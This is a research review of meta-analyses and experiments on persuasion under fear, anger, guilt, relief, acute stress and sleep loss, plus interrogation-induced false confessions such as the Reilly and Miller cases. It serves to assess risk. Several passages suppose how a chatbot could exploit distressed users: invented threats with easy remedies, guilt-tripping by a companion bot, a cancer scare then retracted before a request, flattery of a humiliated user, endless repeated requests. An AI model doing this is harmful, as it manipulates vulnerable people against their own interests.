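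Messages that said the remedy works had an average effect of 0.35, against 0.18 for messages that left this out. Messages that told people they could carry out the remedy did no better than those that didn't (0.29 against 0.31), but Bigsby and Albarracín found only one report that had varied this reassurance separately, so its true effect may be larger. Messages that cast doubt on the remedy still had a positive average effect of 0.23 across 17 comparisons, although under Witte's model people should have rejected them.

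Frightening messages were also about twice as effective when they recommended a one-off action, such as getting vaccinated, as when they recommended a lasting habit (0.43 against 0.21). Transferring money and cancelling a medical appointment are one-off actions too, and a frightened person can do either before the fear passes.

The results for individual samples include a 1974 experiment by Reginald Smart and Dianne Fejer. Frightening messages about marijuana had almost no effect on intentions among people who did not use it (−0.05) and a slightly negative effect among people who did (−0.17). Frightening messages about a fictional drug had a very large effect (1.66). People had no experience of the fictional drug, or prior opinion about it, that could help them resist the warning. This is a single experiment, but it suggests that warnings about an invented danger may persuade people more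 easily than exaggerated warnings about a familiar one.

Fear doesn't seem to help weak arguments more than strong ones. Six experiments in the collection tested frightening content with both kinds of argument. In all six, averaged across subgroups, the frightening content added at least as much persuasion to strong arguments as to weak ones. This evidence is weak because most of the groups were small, but it doesn't support the idea that frightened readers stop noticing poor reasoning.

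### The dispute over fear appeals

Researchers have argued for decades about whether health campaigns should frighten people. In 2013, Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok re-analysed the evidence, focusing on experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour. They found that threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Bigsby and Albarracín report an effect of 0.31 for threat under high efficacy, from six comparisons. The overall effect on behaviour was 0.11, from eight comparisons, and was not statistically significant.

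Tannenbaum and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in a 2015 meta-analysis. On average, frightening messages worked with or without an efficacy statement, and the researchers found no circumstances in which the messages backfired. Kok, Peters and others criticised fear appeals again in 2018, calling faith in them a "false belief" that ignores theory and misinterprets evidence. Moussaoui and colleagues cite seven published responses. In one, Benjamin White and Dolores Albarracín, who had worked on the meta-analysis, replied that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments.

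Much of the disagreement is about which experiments should count. The 2013 result rests on eight comparisons, which are too few to rule out a small effect, so it does not show that fear fails without efficacy. The larger collection is more precise, but it mixes behaviour with attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change. When its messages stressed only how severe a danger was, the interval for behaviour included zero (−0.08 to 0.42). The finding that nothing backfired is about averages, and in a 1966 experiment by Howard Leventhal and Jean Watts, the more frightening message moved 52 smokers strongly in the wrong direction (−1.57).

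Newer research also provides little evidence on behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the articles measured behaviour, and it reported that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart did not change how many people had a tetanus vaccination.

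Researchers in both camps agree that fear works best alongside a credible remedy. Health campaigners cannot always offer one, because some remedies, such as giving up smoking, are hard to carry out. Someone willing to lie can invent both a danger and an easy remedy for it.

### Anger

The meta-analysis of anger by Walter and colleagues covers 55 experiments with 6,805 people and compares people whom researchers had made angry with people in a neutral condition. It reports effect sizes as correlations (r), which for small values are about half of d. The average effect was −.03 on attitudes, .06 on intentions and .15 on behaviour, and only the effect on behaviour was statistically significant.

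The behaviour result is weak evidence about belief, because 11 of the 13 experiments behind it were about negotiation, where people can make concessions without changing their minds.

Anger caused by the message itself had a small and uncertain effect on attitudes (.03), while anger people already felt for some other reason made them slightly less persuadable (−.09). A chatbot would therefore gain little, on average, from trying to persuade a user while they are angry about something else. As with fear, messages were more persuasive when they said the recommended action would work (.07 versus −.08).

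Mild anger was also associated with slightly positive effects on attitudes, and stronger anger with negative ones. Strong arguments had an advantage over weak ones only when anger was mild (.10 against −.04), which fits the earlier suggestion that intense emotion disrupts people's ability to judge arguments. However, neither strong nor weak arguments had a clear effect on the angrier groups, so intense anger didn't make them gullible. These comparisons rest on only five or six experiments each.

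### Guilt

People who feel guilty usually want to make amends, and a guilt appeal offers them a way to do so. *When guilt works* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) combined 26 studies with a total of 7,512 people and found an average effect of g = 0.19, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.28. The statistic g is almost the same as d, with a correction for small samples.

This average partly reflects success in making people feel guilty, because it includes the effect on guilt itself, which was the largest (0.46). The effect was 0.29 on intentions, 0.16 on behaviour and 0.14 on attitudes. It was −0.01 on what Peng and colleagues classed as cognition, the outcome closest to belief.

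Guilt appeals were more effective when they suggested a way to make amends (0.22 against −0.20, although only three studies tested appeals without one). They were less effective when they blamed the reader for someone's suffering than when they only described the suffering (0.08 against 0.36). People may resist an accusation more than an invitation to help. A companion chatbot might therefore influence a user more by saying how lonely it would be without her than by accusing her of neglecting it.

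The estimate of 0.19 may be too high. The four unpublished studies had an average effect of 0.01, compared with 0.22 for the published ones. The effect was also smaller in the few studies that measured it later, at 0.13 within a week and −0.03 in the one study that waited longer.

The table converts the main averages into points, again assuming a standard deviation of 25.

| Type of message | Outcome | Average effect (d or g) | Points out of 100 |
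|---|---|---|---|
| Frightening, with efficacy statement | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour | 0.43 | 10.8 |
| Frightening, without efficacy statement | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour | 0.21 | 5.3 |
| Guilt-inducing | Attitudes | 0.14 | 3.5 |
| Any message, with anger | Attitudes | −0.06 | −1.5 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the fear figures include intentions and behaviour and often come from comparisons with people who received no message.

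In older meta-analyses by Daniel O'Keefe and by Franklin Boster and colleagues, people who had done something wrong were more likely to comply with a later request (r = .28 and .26). Peng and colleagues point out that guilt may not be the reason. These results, like the concessions in the anger experiments, concern compliance rather than belief.

### Relief after a fright

The Polish psychologists Dariusz Dolinski and Richard Nawrat studied how people respond to requests after a fright suddenly ends. In experiments published in 1998, pedestrians crossing a road illegally heard what sounded like a police whistle, then saw there was no police officer. They were more willing to fill in a questionnaire afterwards than pedestrians who had heard no whistle. Drivers who mistook a leaflet on their windscreen for a parking ticket also became more willing to help once they realised their mistake. In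 a laboratory version, students who expected electric shocks and then learned they had been cancelled agreed to a request more often than students who still expected them.

Dolinski and Nawrat suggested that sudden relief makes people briefly act with little thought. In a follow-up from Dolinski's group, relieved people gave money to a collector even when the collector gave an empty reason for asking. The group did much of the later research on this fear-then-relief technique, so the effect needs more independent testing.

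A chatbot could create the same sequence of fear and relief by suggesting that a symptom might be cancer and then taking it back. If relief works the same way there, the user would be most open to a request just after the alarm had passed, when she might think she was safe. But the experiments involved small favours to strangers and did not test whether relief makes people accept a claim.

### Frightening messages and frightened people

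Tannenbaum and colleagues warn that they compared groups shown more frightening content with groups shown less frightening content, rather than comparing people by whether they were afraid. A frightening message usually contains different facts and images from a mild one, and these can persuade people without frightening them.

Few of the experiments measured whether people believed a factual claim. They typically measured whether people approved of something or intended to do it, and someone can decide to floss more without learning anything new about dental health. Emotional messages might affect beliefs differently. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a meta-analysis of road-safety messages, cites Schwarz and Clore's view that the direct effects of emotion are "more mental than behavioral". If they are right, studies of behaviour could underestimate how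 far fear changes what people think.

Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed people pictures of sick children to illustrate the dangers of not vaccinating. According to *Misinformation lingers in memory*, the pictures increased belief in the false claim that vaccines cause autism. People's fear of the disease may have spread to the vaccine.

Two older experiments in the fear collection are more relevant to distress because they reported results separately for more and less anxious people. In a 1954 experiment by Janis and Feshbach, frightening content reduced persuasion more among anxious people (−0.68) than among less anxious ones (−0.14). In a 1970 experiment by John Wheatley and Sadaomi Oshikawa, it reduced persuasion among anxious people (−0.14) but increased it among less anxious ones (0.30). These results are the opposite of the earlier suggestion that fearmongering works better on people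 prone to anxiety.

The groups had between 47 and 80 people, and the gap between them was not large enough in either experiment to rule out chance. The researchers also did not randomly assign anyone to be anxious. Neither message included an efficacy statement, so the anxious people may have resisted because they saw no way to avoid the threat. They might have responded quite differently to a frightening message that offered one.

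## Experiments on acute stress and lost sleep

Researchers can assign people to a stressful task or a night without sleep instead of recruiting people who are already anxious or tired. Acute stress, a short-lived reaction to threat or pressure, has made people change their beliefs more in response to bad news when they were dreading an ordeal, but less when they had just been through one. Sleep-deprived people were more likely to go along with false statements, but those experiments measured memory and compliance, not belief.

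### How laboratories cause stress and check for it

Most of the stress experiments use some form of the Trier Social Stress Test, which combines public speaking with mental arithmetic. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* (Popovic, Bentele and colleagues, 2020) used a version in which participants had five minutes to prepare a pitch for a job they wanted. They then spoke on camera to two interviewers in white coats, who kept their faces blank and told anyone who stopped early to carry on. Next, participants counted down from a four-digit number in steps of 17, starting again after each mistake. The control group did similar tasks without an audience, making private notes about a job and counting down silently in ones.

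Some laboratories only tell participants that they will have to give a speech, then run the main task while they wait. Others have participants hold a hand in ice water, which is stressful but doesn't involve being judged by others.

The body reacts to stress in two stages. The heart speeds up and the skin sweats within moments, while the hormone cortisol rises more slowly. Cortisol peaks 20 to 40 minutes after the stress begins and stays raised for 40 to 60 minutes after the stress ends, according to Cingl (2018) in *Social learning under acute stress*. Researchers check that a stress procedure worked by asking people how they feel, recording heart rate or sweating, and measuring cortisol in saliva.

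These checks often give different results. In Popovic and colleagues' experiment, people stopped feeling stressed soon after the test, but their cortisol remained above the control group's for the rest of the session. Two groups that researchers both call "stressed" may therefore be in quite different states.

### Bad news while waiting for an ordeal

In *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018) told 19 people that they would have to give a filmed speech to a panel of judges at the end of the session and showed them the room where it would happen. The speech never took place. Another 16 people expected to write a short essay that nobody would judge.

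Everyone then estimated their own chance of suffering each of 40 misfortunes, such as burglary or card fraud. After each estimate they saw the average risk for people like them, and later they estimated their own risk again. An average of 35% for burglary would be bad news to someone who had guessed 20% but good news to someone who had guessed 50%.

Garrett and colleagues calculated how closely the size of each person's revisions followed the gap between their first estimate and the average. In the control group, revisions followed good news more closely than bad news, an optimistic pattern that earlier studies had also found. The people expecting to give a speech showed no such difference, because they responded more to bad news than the control group did and about as much to good news. They remembered the figures no better, so memory does not explain the result.

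The result is fragile because the study had only 35 people. The threatened group also reported more anxiety before anyone mentioned a speech (10.4 against 8.6 on a scale from 6 to 24), although the main analysis adjusted for this. In a second study, 28 firefighters did a similar task while on duty, and those who were more anxious showed less of the optimistic pattern (r = −0.51). The study did not manipulate their anxiety, so something else may explain the link.

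*Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions* (Globig, Witte and colleagues, 2021) used the same threat in a larger experiment with 83 people. Participants watched televisions and telephones pass along an animated conveyor belt and judged whether they were in a factory that made mostly televisions or one that made mostly telephones ("mostly" meant 60%). They earned points for a correct answer. They also gained points whenever they were in one of the factories and lost points whenever they were in the other, whatever they answered. One conclusion was therefore unwelcome, but wishful thinking could only reduce their earnings.

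The control group correctly identified the welcome factory 80% of the time and the unwelcome one 72% of the time. For the threatened group, the figures were 76% and 77%. Average accuracy was almost the same in both groups, at about 76%, so threat removed a bias without making people worse at the task. A statistical model of the choices suggested that threatened people gave more weight to each piece of unwelcome evidence, rather than starting out expecting the unwelcome factory.

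Both experiments come from Tali Sharot's laboratory, and neither shows that anxious people believe false bad news. The risk figures came from real statistics, and the control group was wrong to discount them. But participants couldn't check the figures and probably would have responded the same way to invented ones. Someone waiting for a biopsy result might need fewer hints than usual to conclude that her doctor is hiding something, and a chatbot could supply those hints, true or false.

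### Alarming articles after the ordeal is over

Popovic and colleagues analysed data from 141 people, 73 of whom had just completed the speech and arithmetic tasks. Everyone read six real, mostly alarming articles about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical that very few of them had heard of. Participants rated their concern about triclosan from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

| Group | Concern before | Concern after | Rise |
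|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 26.4 | 49.8 | 23.4 |
| Stressed | 32.6 | 44.0 | 11.3 |

Concern rose by 12 points less in the stressed group (d = 0.56). About half of this gap was present at the start, when the stressed group was 6 points more concerned than the other group. After reading, it was 6 points less concerned. The starting difference may be due to chance, and ratings tend to rise less among people who happen to give a high first rating.

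The researchers also used a formula that allows for the starting point:

change in concern = α × (signal − initial concern)

Concern is divided by 100 here. The signal, 0.81, is the proportion of the articles' clearly positive or negative statements that were negative. α is the fraction of the distance between readers' initial concern and the signal that they moved. It was 0.234 ÷ (0.81 − 0.264) = 0.43 for the control group and 0.113 ÷ (0.81 − 0.326) = 0.23 for the stressed group. Even allowing for the different starting points, the articles had about half as much influence on stressed readers. The formula is rough because it treats a proportion of negative statements as a level of concern.

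People whose cortisol rose more became less concerned by the articles, and the rise in cortisol statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points. This does not prove that cortisol was responsible, since the researchers did not control how much each person's cortisol rose. But people who felt more stressed when they gave a rating were more concerned, both before and after the articles, and their concern changed about as much as other people's.

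Participants then wrote a message to inform another person about triclosan. Negative statements made up 37% of the stressed group's messages and 43% of the control group's, so the stressed participants, who had been harder to alarm, also passed on less alarm. Popovic and colleagues suggest that neglecting unpleasant information may help people calm down after a threat. If so, stressed people should be easier to influence with reassuring articles, but the experiment did not include any. It might then be easier for an AI system to make a shaken user overlook a real danger than to frighten her.

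### Flattering feedback and other people's choices

In *Self-beneficial belief updating as a coping mechanism for stress-induced negative affect*, Czekalla, Stierand and colleagues (2021) studied people's beliefs about their own ability. Of the 89 participants, 29 gave a speech to a selection committee, 30 held a hand in ice water for up to three minutes, and 30 read a text aloud alone in a room. All of them then estimated the heights of houses and the weights of animals. Before each question they predicted how well they would do compared with other students, and afterwards they received a fake score. The scores made each person seem good at one kind of question and poor at the other.

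The ice-water and control groups changed their predictions more after disappointing scores than after pleasing ones, but the speech group did not. Across all participants, those who became more embarrassed, angry, frustrated and stressed later learned in a more self-flattering way, as did those whose cortisol rose more. In the speech group, people who learned this way also felt better by the end. The researchers interpret this as coping, though people who were already recovering may have found it easier to believe good scores.

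The invented scores changed what all three groups expected of themselves, so people could be misled without being stressed. The speech affected how much they believed praise relative to criticism. A user who has just been humiliated at work might similarly be more willing than usual to believe a chatbot that tells her she is brilliant and her manager is a fool, which a sycophantic system would tend to say anyway.

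Cingl tested whether stress makes people rely more on others. A computer chose one of two bags, one containing mostly blue marbles and the other mostly yellow, and the 140 participants had to work out which it had chosen. They saw the colours of a few marbles drawn from the bag, then saw which bag some of the other participants thought more likely. After each piece of information they moved a slider to show how probable they thought each bag was, and more accurate answers earned more money. They played five paid rounds before the stress or control procedure and eight after it.

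The stressed group's cortisol rose clearly and their mood worsened, but stress had no visible effect on their answers. Stress changed the extra weight they gave to other people's choices, compared with the marbles they saw themselves, by −0.015 points (95% confidence interval about −1.9 to 1.8) on a scale where 50 points separate complete uncertainty from certainty. The experiment therefore rules out all but small effects on this measure. Stress did not clearly affect how people used the marbles either.

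Cingl had expected stressed people to follow others more. In an earlier experiment that gave this some support, US Navy students became more willing to accept a partner's opinion when threatened with tear gas. Cingl points out that the experiment measured conformity crudely and offered no evidence that the students were actually stressed. The partner's rank and the wish to keep the peace might also have influenced the students, whereas Cingl's participants had no reason to please anonymous players.

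### Whether timing explains the conflict

| Study | People analysed | Stressful event | What people judged | Result under stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrett and colleagues | 35 | Speech still to come | Their own risk of misfortune | More response to bad news |
| Globig and colleagues | 83 | Speech still to come | Which factory they were in | Weaker evidence enough for the unwelcome answer |
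| Popovic and colleagues | 141 | Speech and sums, finished | Concern about a chemical | Less response to alarming articles |
| Czekalla and colleagues | 89 | Speech or ice water, finished | Their own ability | After the speech, no extra response to bad scores |
| Cingl | 140 | Speech and sums, finished | Which bag the computer chose | No change |

An explanation based on timing fits these results best. People have reason to look out for danger while a threat is still ahead, and in both experiments where participants expected to give a speech, they gave more weight to unwelcome information. Once the threat has passed, cortisol may help to end the alarm by making people less responsive to further bad news. Czekalla and colleagues cite other research with the same pattern, in which people learned less from rewards during stress and more from them afterwards. The triclosan study also fits, because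 people who still felt stressed were more worried.

However, none of the five experiments gave the same task to people awaiting a stressful event and to people who had just finished one. The studies that tested people beforehand all come from one laboratory and used different tasks from the studies that tested people afterward. In Garrett and colleagues' study, cortisol did not predict how people responded to bad news, but only 27 people had usable samples, too few to rule out a link.

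Whether the news is good or bad probably matters too. Cingl's marble task and Globig and colleagues' conveyor belt task were almost the same, but only the conveyor belt task had an unwelcome answer, which was one of the factories. Stress may change beliefs only when people care which answer is true. The two experiments also differed in timing, so they can't show whether this is the case.

The type of belief seems to matter less. Threat affected beliefs about burglary and about an imaginary factory in similar ways, so the subject did not have to be personal or frightening for threat to have an effect.

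In all five experiments the stress was incidental, because the speeches had nothing to do with triclosan or card fraud. Popovic and colleagues warn that when information concerns the source of the stress, people pay more attention to its negative side. Someone who asks a chatbot about fraud just after a frightening call from their bank may therefore be easier to alarm than these results suggest. Stress can also last much longer than an hour, and Garrett and colleagues speculate that prolonged threat could gradually build up pessimistic beliefs. They cite their earlier finding that people with major depression responded more to bad news than healthy people did.

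### Lost sleep and false details

In *Sleep deprivation increases formation of false memory*, Lo, Chong and colleagues (2016) tested whether tired people accept false details about something they have seen. Participants looked at photographs of two crimes, a car break-in and a robbery. Forty minutes later they read descriptions of the same events, in which 24 details contradicted the photographs. After another 20 minutes they answered multiple-choice questions, with instructions to rely only on the photographs.

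In the first experiment, 58 young adults had either spent eight or five hours in bed each night for a week, or stayed awake all of the previous night. In the second, 54 adolescents spent either nine or five hours in bed each night for a week. The table shows how much more often the sleep-deprived groups gave answers that matched the false details.

| Sleep loss | Effect compared with rested people (d) | Statistically significant |
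|---|---|---|
| One night without sleep, young adults | 0.99 | Yes |
| Seven short nights, young adults | 0.53 | No |
| Seven short nights, adolescents | 0.58 | Yes, narrowly |

Short nights had almost the same estimated effect on adults as on adolescents, so the results don't show that only adolescents are affected. The estimates are also imprecise. With about 20 people in each group, an effect size (d) of 0.99 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.3 to 1.7.

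The experiments measured memory. People sometimes choose a detail from the text because they are guessing or know they read it there. When Lo and colleagues counted only the false details that participants said they had seen in the photographs, sleep-deprived people still scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant in either experiment.

The participants were also short of sleep when they first saw the photographs. Lo and colleagues think the participants therefore stored a weaker memory of the crimes, which the text could overwrite more easily. Similarly, a woman might have a confused argument with her sister after a sleepless night and then describe it to a chatbot. If the chatbot's summary makes the sister sound crueller than she was, the woman may not remember the argument clearly enough to notice. This differs from a tired person giving up a belief that she formed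 when rested.

### Signing a false statement

In *Sleep deprivation and false confessions*, Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues (2016) had 88 students do computer tasks in a laboratory and repeatedly warned them never to press the Escape key, because this could destroy data. About a week later, the students came back for a night. Half slept for eight hours and half stayed awake. In the morning, each student saw a statement that described their visits and falsely claimed that they had pressed the key in the first session. The researchers asked the students to confirm the statement by typing their name, then showed it again to those who refused and repeated the request.

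| | Rested (44) | Sleep-deprived (44) | Ratio of rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed at the first request | 8 (18%) | 22 (50%) | 2.75 | 4.5 |
| Signed after one or two requests | 17 (39%) | 30 (68%) | 1.8 | 3.4 |

The last two columns are easy to confuse. The ratio of rates divides one group's share of signers by the other's, which at the first request gives 50% ÷ 18.2% = 2.75. The odds are the number who signed divided by the number who refused. At the first request, the odds were 22 ÷ 22 = 1 for the sleep-deprived students and 8 ÷ 36 = 0.22 for the rested ones, so the odds ratio is 4.5. When an outcome is common, the odds ratio is much further from 1 than the ratio of rates. Krizan and Curran (2024), in *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence*, cite this experiment and one other for the claim that sleep-deprived people were "five times more likely" to sign. In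 Frenda and colleagues' data they were less than three times as likely. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.7 to 11.8.

Of the students who had refused the first request, a quarter of the rested ones (9 of 36) and slightly more than a third of the sleep-deprived ones (8 of 22) agreed to the second. Asking again worked even on some of the students who had slept well, and a chatbot can repeat a request indefinitely.

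Unhappiness did not seem to cause the effect, since students who signed reported about the same levels of positive and negative feelings as those who refused. Sleepiness predicted signing much better. The odds of signing were 4.5 times higher among students who rated their sleepiness in the top two of seven levels. The sleepless night also affected students more if they had answered logic puzzles impulsively a week earlier. Exhaustion and distress often occur together, but these findings suggest that exhaustion can matter on its own.

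The experiment measured compliance. Nobody asked the students whether they believed they had pressed the key, and a student who had been up all night might have signed to go home to bed. The consequences of signing were also unclear. Krizan and Curran suggest that tired people could confess falsely because they want the questioning to stop or because they become confused enough to accept that they are guilty. Frenda and colleagues' results fit both explanations. Frenda and colleagues also did not ask anyone to sign a true admission, so sleep loss may have made the students more willing to agree with any statement.

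Krizan and Curran add that people who have lost sleep often misjudge how impaired they are. A user who knows she is tired may still trust her judgement more than she should.

### Whether self-control runs out

One explanation of why tired people give in is that they have used up their self-control. Roy Baumeister and colleagues introduced the idea of ego depletion in 1998. They proposed that self-control depends on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. Resisting persuasion takes effort, because a person has to think of objections and stick to them. If ego depletion is real, someone who has spent all day being polite to difficult customers might have little resistance left by the evening.

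*Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (Englert and Bertrams, 2021) describes the usual experiment, which has two tasks. The first requires self-control from one group but not the other, and the second measures how much self-control each group has left. In an early version of the first task, participants crossed out every letter "e" in a text until it became a habit. Some then had to follow complicated new rules that made them resist the habit, while the control group kept crossing out every "e".

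Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) report in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise* that their early meta-analysis of published studies found an average effect of d = 0.62. The meta-analysis covered 198 tests, according to *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task*. Small studies are more likely to be published if they find an effect, and when other researchers corrected the same data for this, the average fell close to zero.

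Hagger and Chatzisarantis then led *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, which tested 2,141 participants in 23 laboratories and did not find the effect. Dang (2016) objected in a commentary that the replication's letter task had complicated rules but never built up a habit for people to resist, so it may not have depleted anyone. That objection does not apply to *No Evidence of the Ego-Depletion Effect across Task Characteristics and Individual Differences* (Lurquin, Michaelson and colleagues, 2016), in which participants had to control their attention while watching a video. It found no effect either. Kathleen Vohs later led another multi-laboratory test, but Englert and Bertrams argue that it provided no evidence for or against ego depletion.

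Some researchers still rely on the idea. *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations* (2025) uses it to explain why suspects confess. But large studies have had such difficulty finding the effect that it is a poor basis for claiming that a hard day leaves people open to persuasion. The replications measured performance on self-control tasks, not opinions, so they weaken the proposed mechanism but don't test persuasion.

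They also do not undermine the experiments on lost sleep. Crossing out letters for a few minutes is much less of a strain than staying awake all night, and sleep loss could reduce resistance in other ways. Krizan and Curran describe evidence that sleep loss impairs attention and working memory and makes people avoid effort and rely more on mental shortcuts. The sums in the mood experiments also differ from depletion, because listeners did them while the message was playing. The sums took up their attention, which stopped them from distinguishing strong arguments from weak ones.

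### Beliefs after recovery

None of these researchers argued with stressed or exhausted people and then checked what they believed once they had recovered. Popovic and colleagues measured concern at the end of the same session, and Lo and colleagues tested memory at the same point. Frenda and colleagues told their students the truth immediately after the final request, which was ethical but left no false belief to follow up.

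A direct test would have people rate a set of claims while rested, then randomly assign them to sleep or stay awake. In the morning, half of each group would talk to a chatbot that argued for some of the claims, and the other half would talk to a chatbot about something unrelated. Everyone would rate the claims again immediately afterwards and after several normal nights of sleep. If the sleep-deprived group's extra agreement disappeared by the last rating, it would have been either compliance or a belief that did not outlast the exhaustion. If it remained, exhaustion would have helped to create a lasting belief. A similar test of stress would need to hold the conversation before the stressful speech for some people and after it for others. Some of the claims would have to be true, since exhaustion or stress might also stop people from accepting good advice.

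## Cases from police interrogation and coercive groups

Some innocent suspects have come to believe that they killed someone after police frightened them for days, which experimenters cannot do. These are the strongest real-world cases of belief change under distress. Other evidence sometimes proves the belief false, and recordings can show when the suspect began to doubt their innocence. But researchers find these cases by starting from known injustices, so they can learn how a false belief formed but not how many people would have resisted the same pressure.

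### Confessing and believing

In 1985 the psychologists Saul Kassin and Lawrence Wrightsman sorted false confessions into three types. Some people confess without pressure, often to shield the real culprit. Others know they are innocent but comply to make the questioning stop. In the third type, which Kassin and Wrightsman called internalised, suspects come to believe they may have committed the crime.

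Peter Reilly, an 18-year-old American who found his mother beaten to death in 1973, became a model for the internalised confession. Kassin, Cleary and colleagues (2025), in *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0*, recount that police questioned him for hours and told him he had failed a lie-detector test, which they said was infallible. Reilly first said the test was giving him doubts, then that it really looked as if he had done it. Finally he described a vivid memory of slashing her throat. A jury convicted him, but the authorities soon released and exonerated him.

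Nobody knows how many false confessors believe their own confessions. For *Confessions and Denials When Guilty and Innocent*, Volbert, May and colleagues (2019) interviewed patients in German secure hospitals, 95 of whom said police had questioned them about an offence they had not committed. Of these, 24 said they had confessed falsely at least once, and 15 of the 24 said they had been protecting the real offender. If these accounts are true, those 15 did not believe they were guilty, so belief change was probably uncommon even among the false confessors.

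The best-known collection of cases is a 2004 study by Steven Drizin and Richard Leo, who gathered 125 proven false confessions from the United States. In most of the cases, according to Criminal Legal News, prosecutors dropped the charges or never filed any. Drizin and Leo accepted four kinds of proof: no crime had happened, the suspect could not physically have committed it, police had caught the real offender, or forensic tests had cleared the suspect. Such proof is more likely to turn up after a murder than after a shoplifting, and people who plead guilty to a lesser charge may never have their confessions re-examined. Farrugia (2025), in *False Confessions*, counted 230 studies, of which only 11 analysed real cases or interrogations.

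### Long interrogations and vulnerable suspects

The interrogations of known length in Drizin and Leo's collection lasted 16.3 hours on average, including any breaks. According to *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations*, 84% lasted more than six hours. North American investigators put the typical interrogation at 1.6 hours.

Kassin and colleagues say the length of the interrogation was known in 47 of the 125 cases. The interrogation-training firm Reid counts 44 in *Does an interrogation that exceeds 6 hours mean that the resulting confession* (2011). Reid has an interest in the dispute, but its count fits the published percentages better, since no whole number of cases out of 47 rounds to 84%. With either count, the average length leaves out almost two thirds of the cases. Long questioning may wear people down, but questioning also lasts longer when an innocent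 person keeps denying the crime, so the figures cannot show how much the extra hours contributed to the confessions.

Samuel Gross and Michael Shaffer analysed 873 exonerations in the United States. Volbert and colleagues report their figures for false confessions:

- 8% of adults with no known mental disorder or impairment (56 of 719)
- 42% of people under 18 (39 of 92)
- 75% of people with a mental disorder or impairment (53 of 70)

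These figures are shares of people whom courts wrongly convicted and later cleared, so the last one does not mean that three quarters of innocent suspects with an impairment confess. Suppose police question 1,000 such suspects and 50 confess, and courts convict and later clear 30 of those 50, along with 10 of the 950 who did not confess. Then 30 of the 40 exonerees, or 75%, confessed, although only 5% of all the suspects did.

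The gap between the groups is harder to explain by selection alone. The odds that an exoneree had confessed were about 37 times higher for people with a disorder or impairment (53 to 17) than for other adults (56 to 663). To produce that gap, a confession would have to raise an impaired person's chances of being wrongly convicted and later exonerated about 37 times as much as it raises another adult's. Lawyers may look harder for an impairment when there is a confession to explain, which would widen the gap somewhat. But youth and mental impairment are not the same as distress, and these figures don't show that a frightened adult becomes as vulnerable as a child.

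### Why people accept a suggestion under questioning

Interrogative suggestibility is the tendency to accept what a questioner implies and to answer accordingly. In 1986 the psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson and his colleague Noel Clark proposed that it depends on whether the person is uncertain of the answer, trusts the questioner, and expects to be able to answer. Suppose an officer asks a witness what colour the robber's scarf was, when the robber wore none. A witness who remembers the robber's bare neck will say so, and one who distrusts the officer may suspect a trick. A witness who is unsure, trusts the officer and thinks she ought to know may say "red". Gudjonsson, Giostra and Vagni (2026) point out in *Differences in Immediate and Delayed Suggestibility Among Children With Dyslexia and Controls* that even then a witness can resist by saying no, saying she doesn't know, or explaining what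 is wrong with the question.

The Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale measures this tendency. An examiner reads out a short story and later asks 20 questions about it, 15 of them misleading. The yield score is the number of misleading questions the person goes along with. The examiner then criticises the person's performance and asks all 20 questions again. The shift score is the number of answers that change after the criticism.

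Stress seems to affect shift more than yield. Charles Morgan and colleagues tested US special operations personnel before and after a highly stressful mock interrogation. Shift and compliance rose afterwards, but yield did not, according to *The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility* (Gudjonsson, Giostra and colleagues, 2024). This suggests that stress weakened resistance to pressure without making false details more convincing. However, practice with the test could have hidden a rise in yield. In another study, 128 children yielded to fewer questions when they retook the test six months later, while their shift scores did not change.

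The case of Engin Raghip, a London man convicted of murder, suggests that distrust can make a person less suggestible. His suggestibility was average when a defence expert tested him in 1987, but abnormally high on two tests the next year. *The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions* (Gudjonsson, 2021) reports that Raghip had been suspicious of the first expert, who had apparently annoyed him. Gudjonsson then studied how suspicion and anger relate to suggestibility, and his findings helped to free Raghip in 1991. Resentment may likewise protect a user from a chatbot's suggestions, but a user who treats the chatbot as a confidant lacks that protection.

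Going along with a leading question doesn't necessarily mean believing the answer. In a 2024 study by Gudjonsson and colleagues, 454 Italian schoolchildren yielded to an average of 7.5 out of 15 misleading questions about a story. When they retold the story a week later, they included an average of only 0.7 false details from those questions. However, they also recalled only about a quarter of the story's true details, so they may have accepted some false details that they didn't mention.

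### The interviews of Stephen Miller

Lynette White was stabbed to death in Cardiff in February 1988. That December, police arrested Stephen Miller, who had lived with her until a few days before her death, and questioned him for about 13 hours over five days. No scientific evidence linked him to the killing. The police recorded every interview, on 19 tapes, so the Court of Appeal could trace his change of position in its judgment, *R v Paris Court of Appeal Judgment 1992*.

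Miller denied being at the scene on the first seven tapes, and he denied involvement more than 300 times in all. On tape 7, one pair of officers shouted at him what they wanted him to say, and his solicitor did not intervene. The judges wrote that, short of physical violence, it was hard to imagine a more intimidating approach.

Tape 8 began within an hour. A second, milder pair of officers suggested that cocaine might have affected Miller's memory. He replied that he was certain he had not been there, but "it could have happened". According to Gudjonsson and colleagues, he cried, voiced doubts about his memory and asked the officers what he was supposed to have done.

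By tape 9 Miller was beginning to accept that he had been present. The officers described the murder to him at length, then insisted that he supply details, such as which way the victim had fallen. They falsely told him that his alibi had collapsed, and said they would go on until they "got it right". They also threatened him more than once with a life sentence, and he sobbed for long periods.

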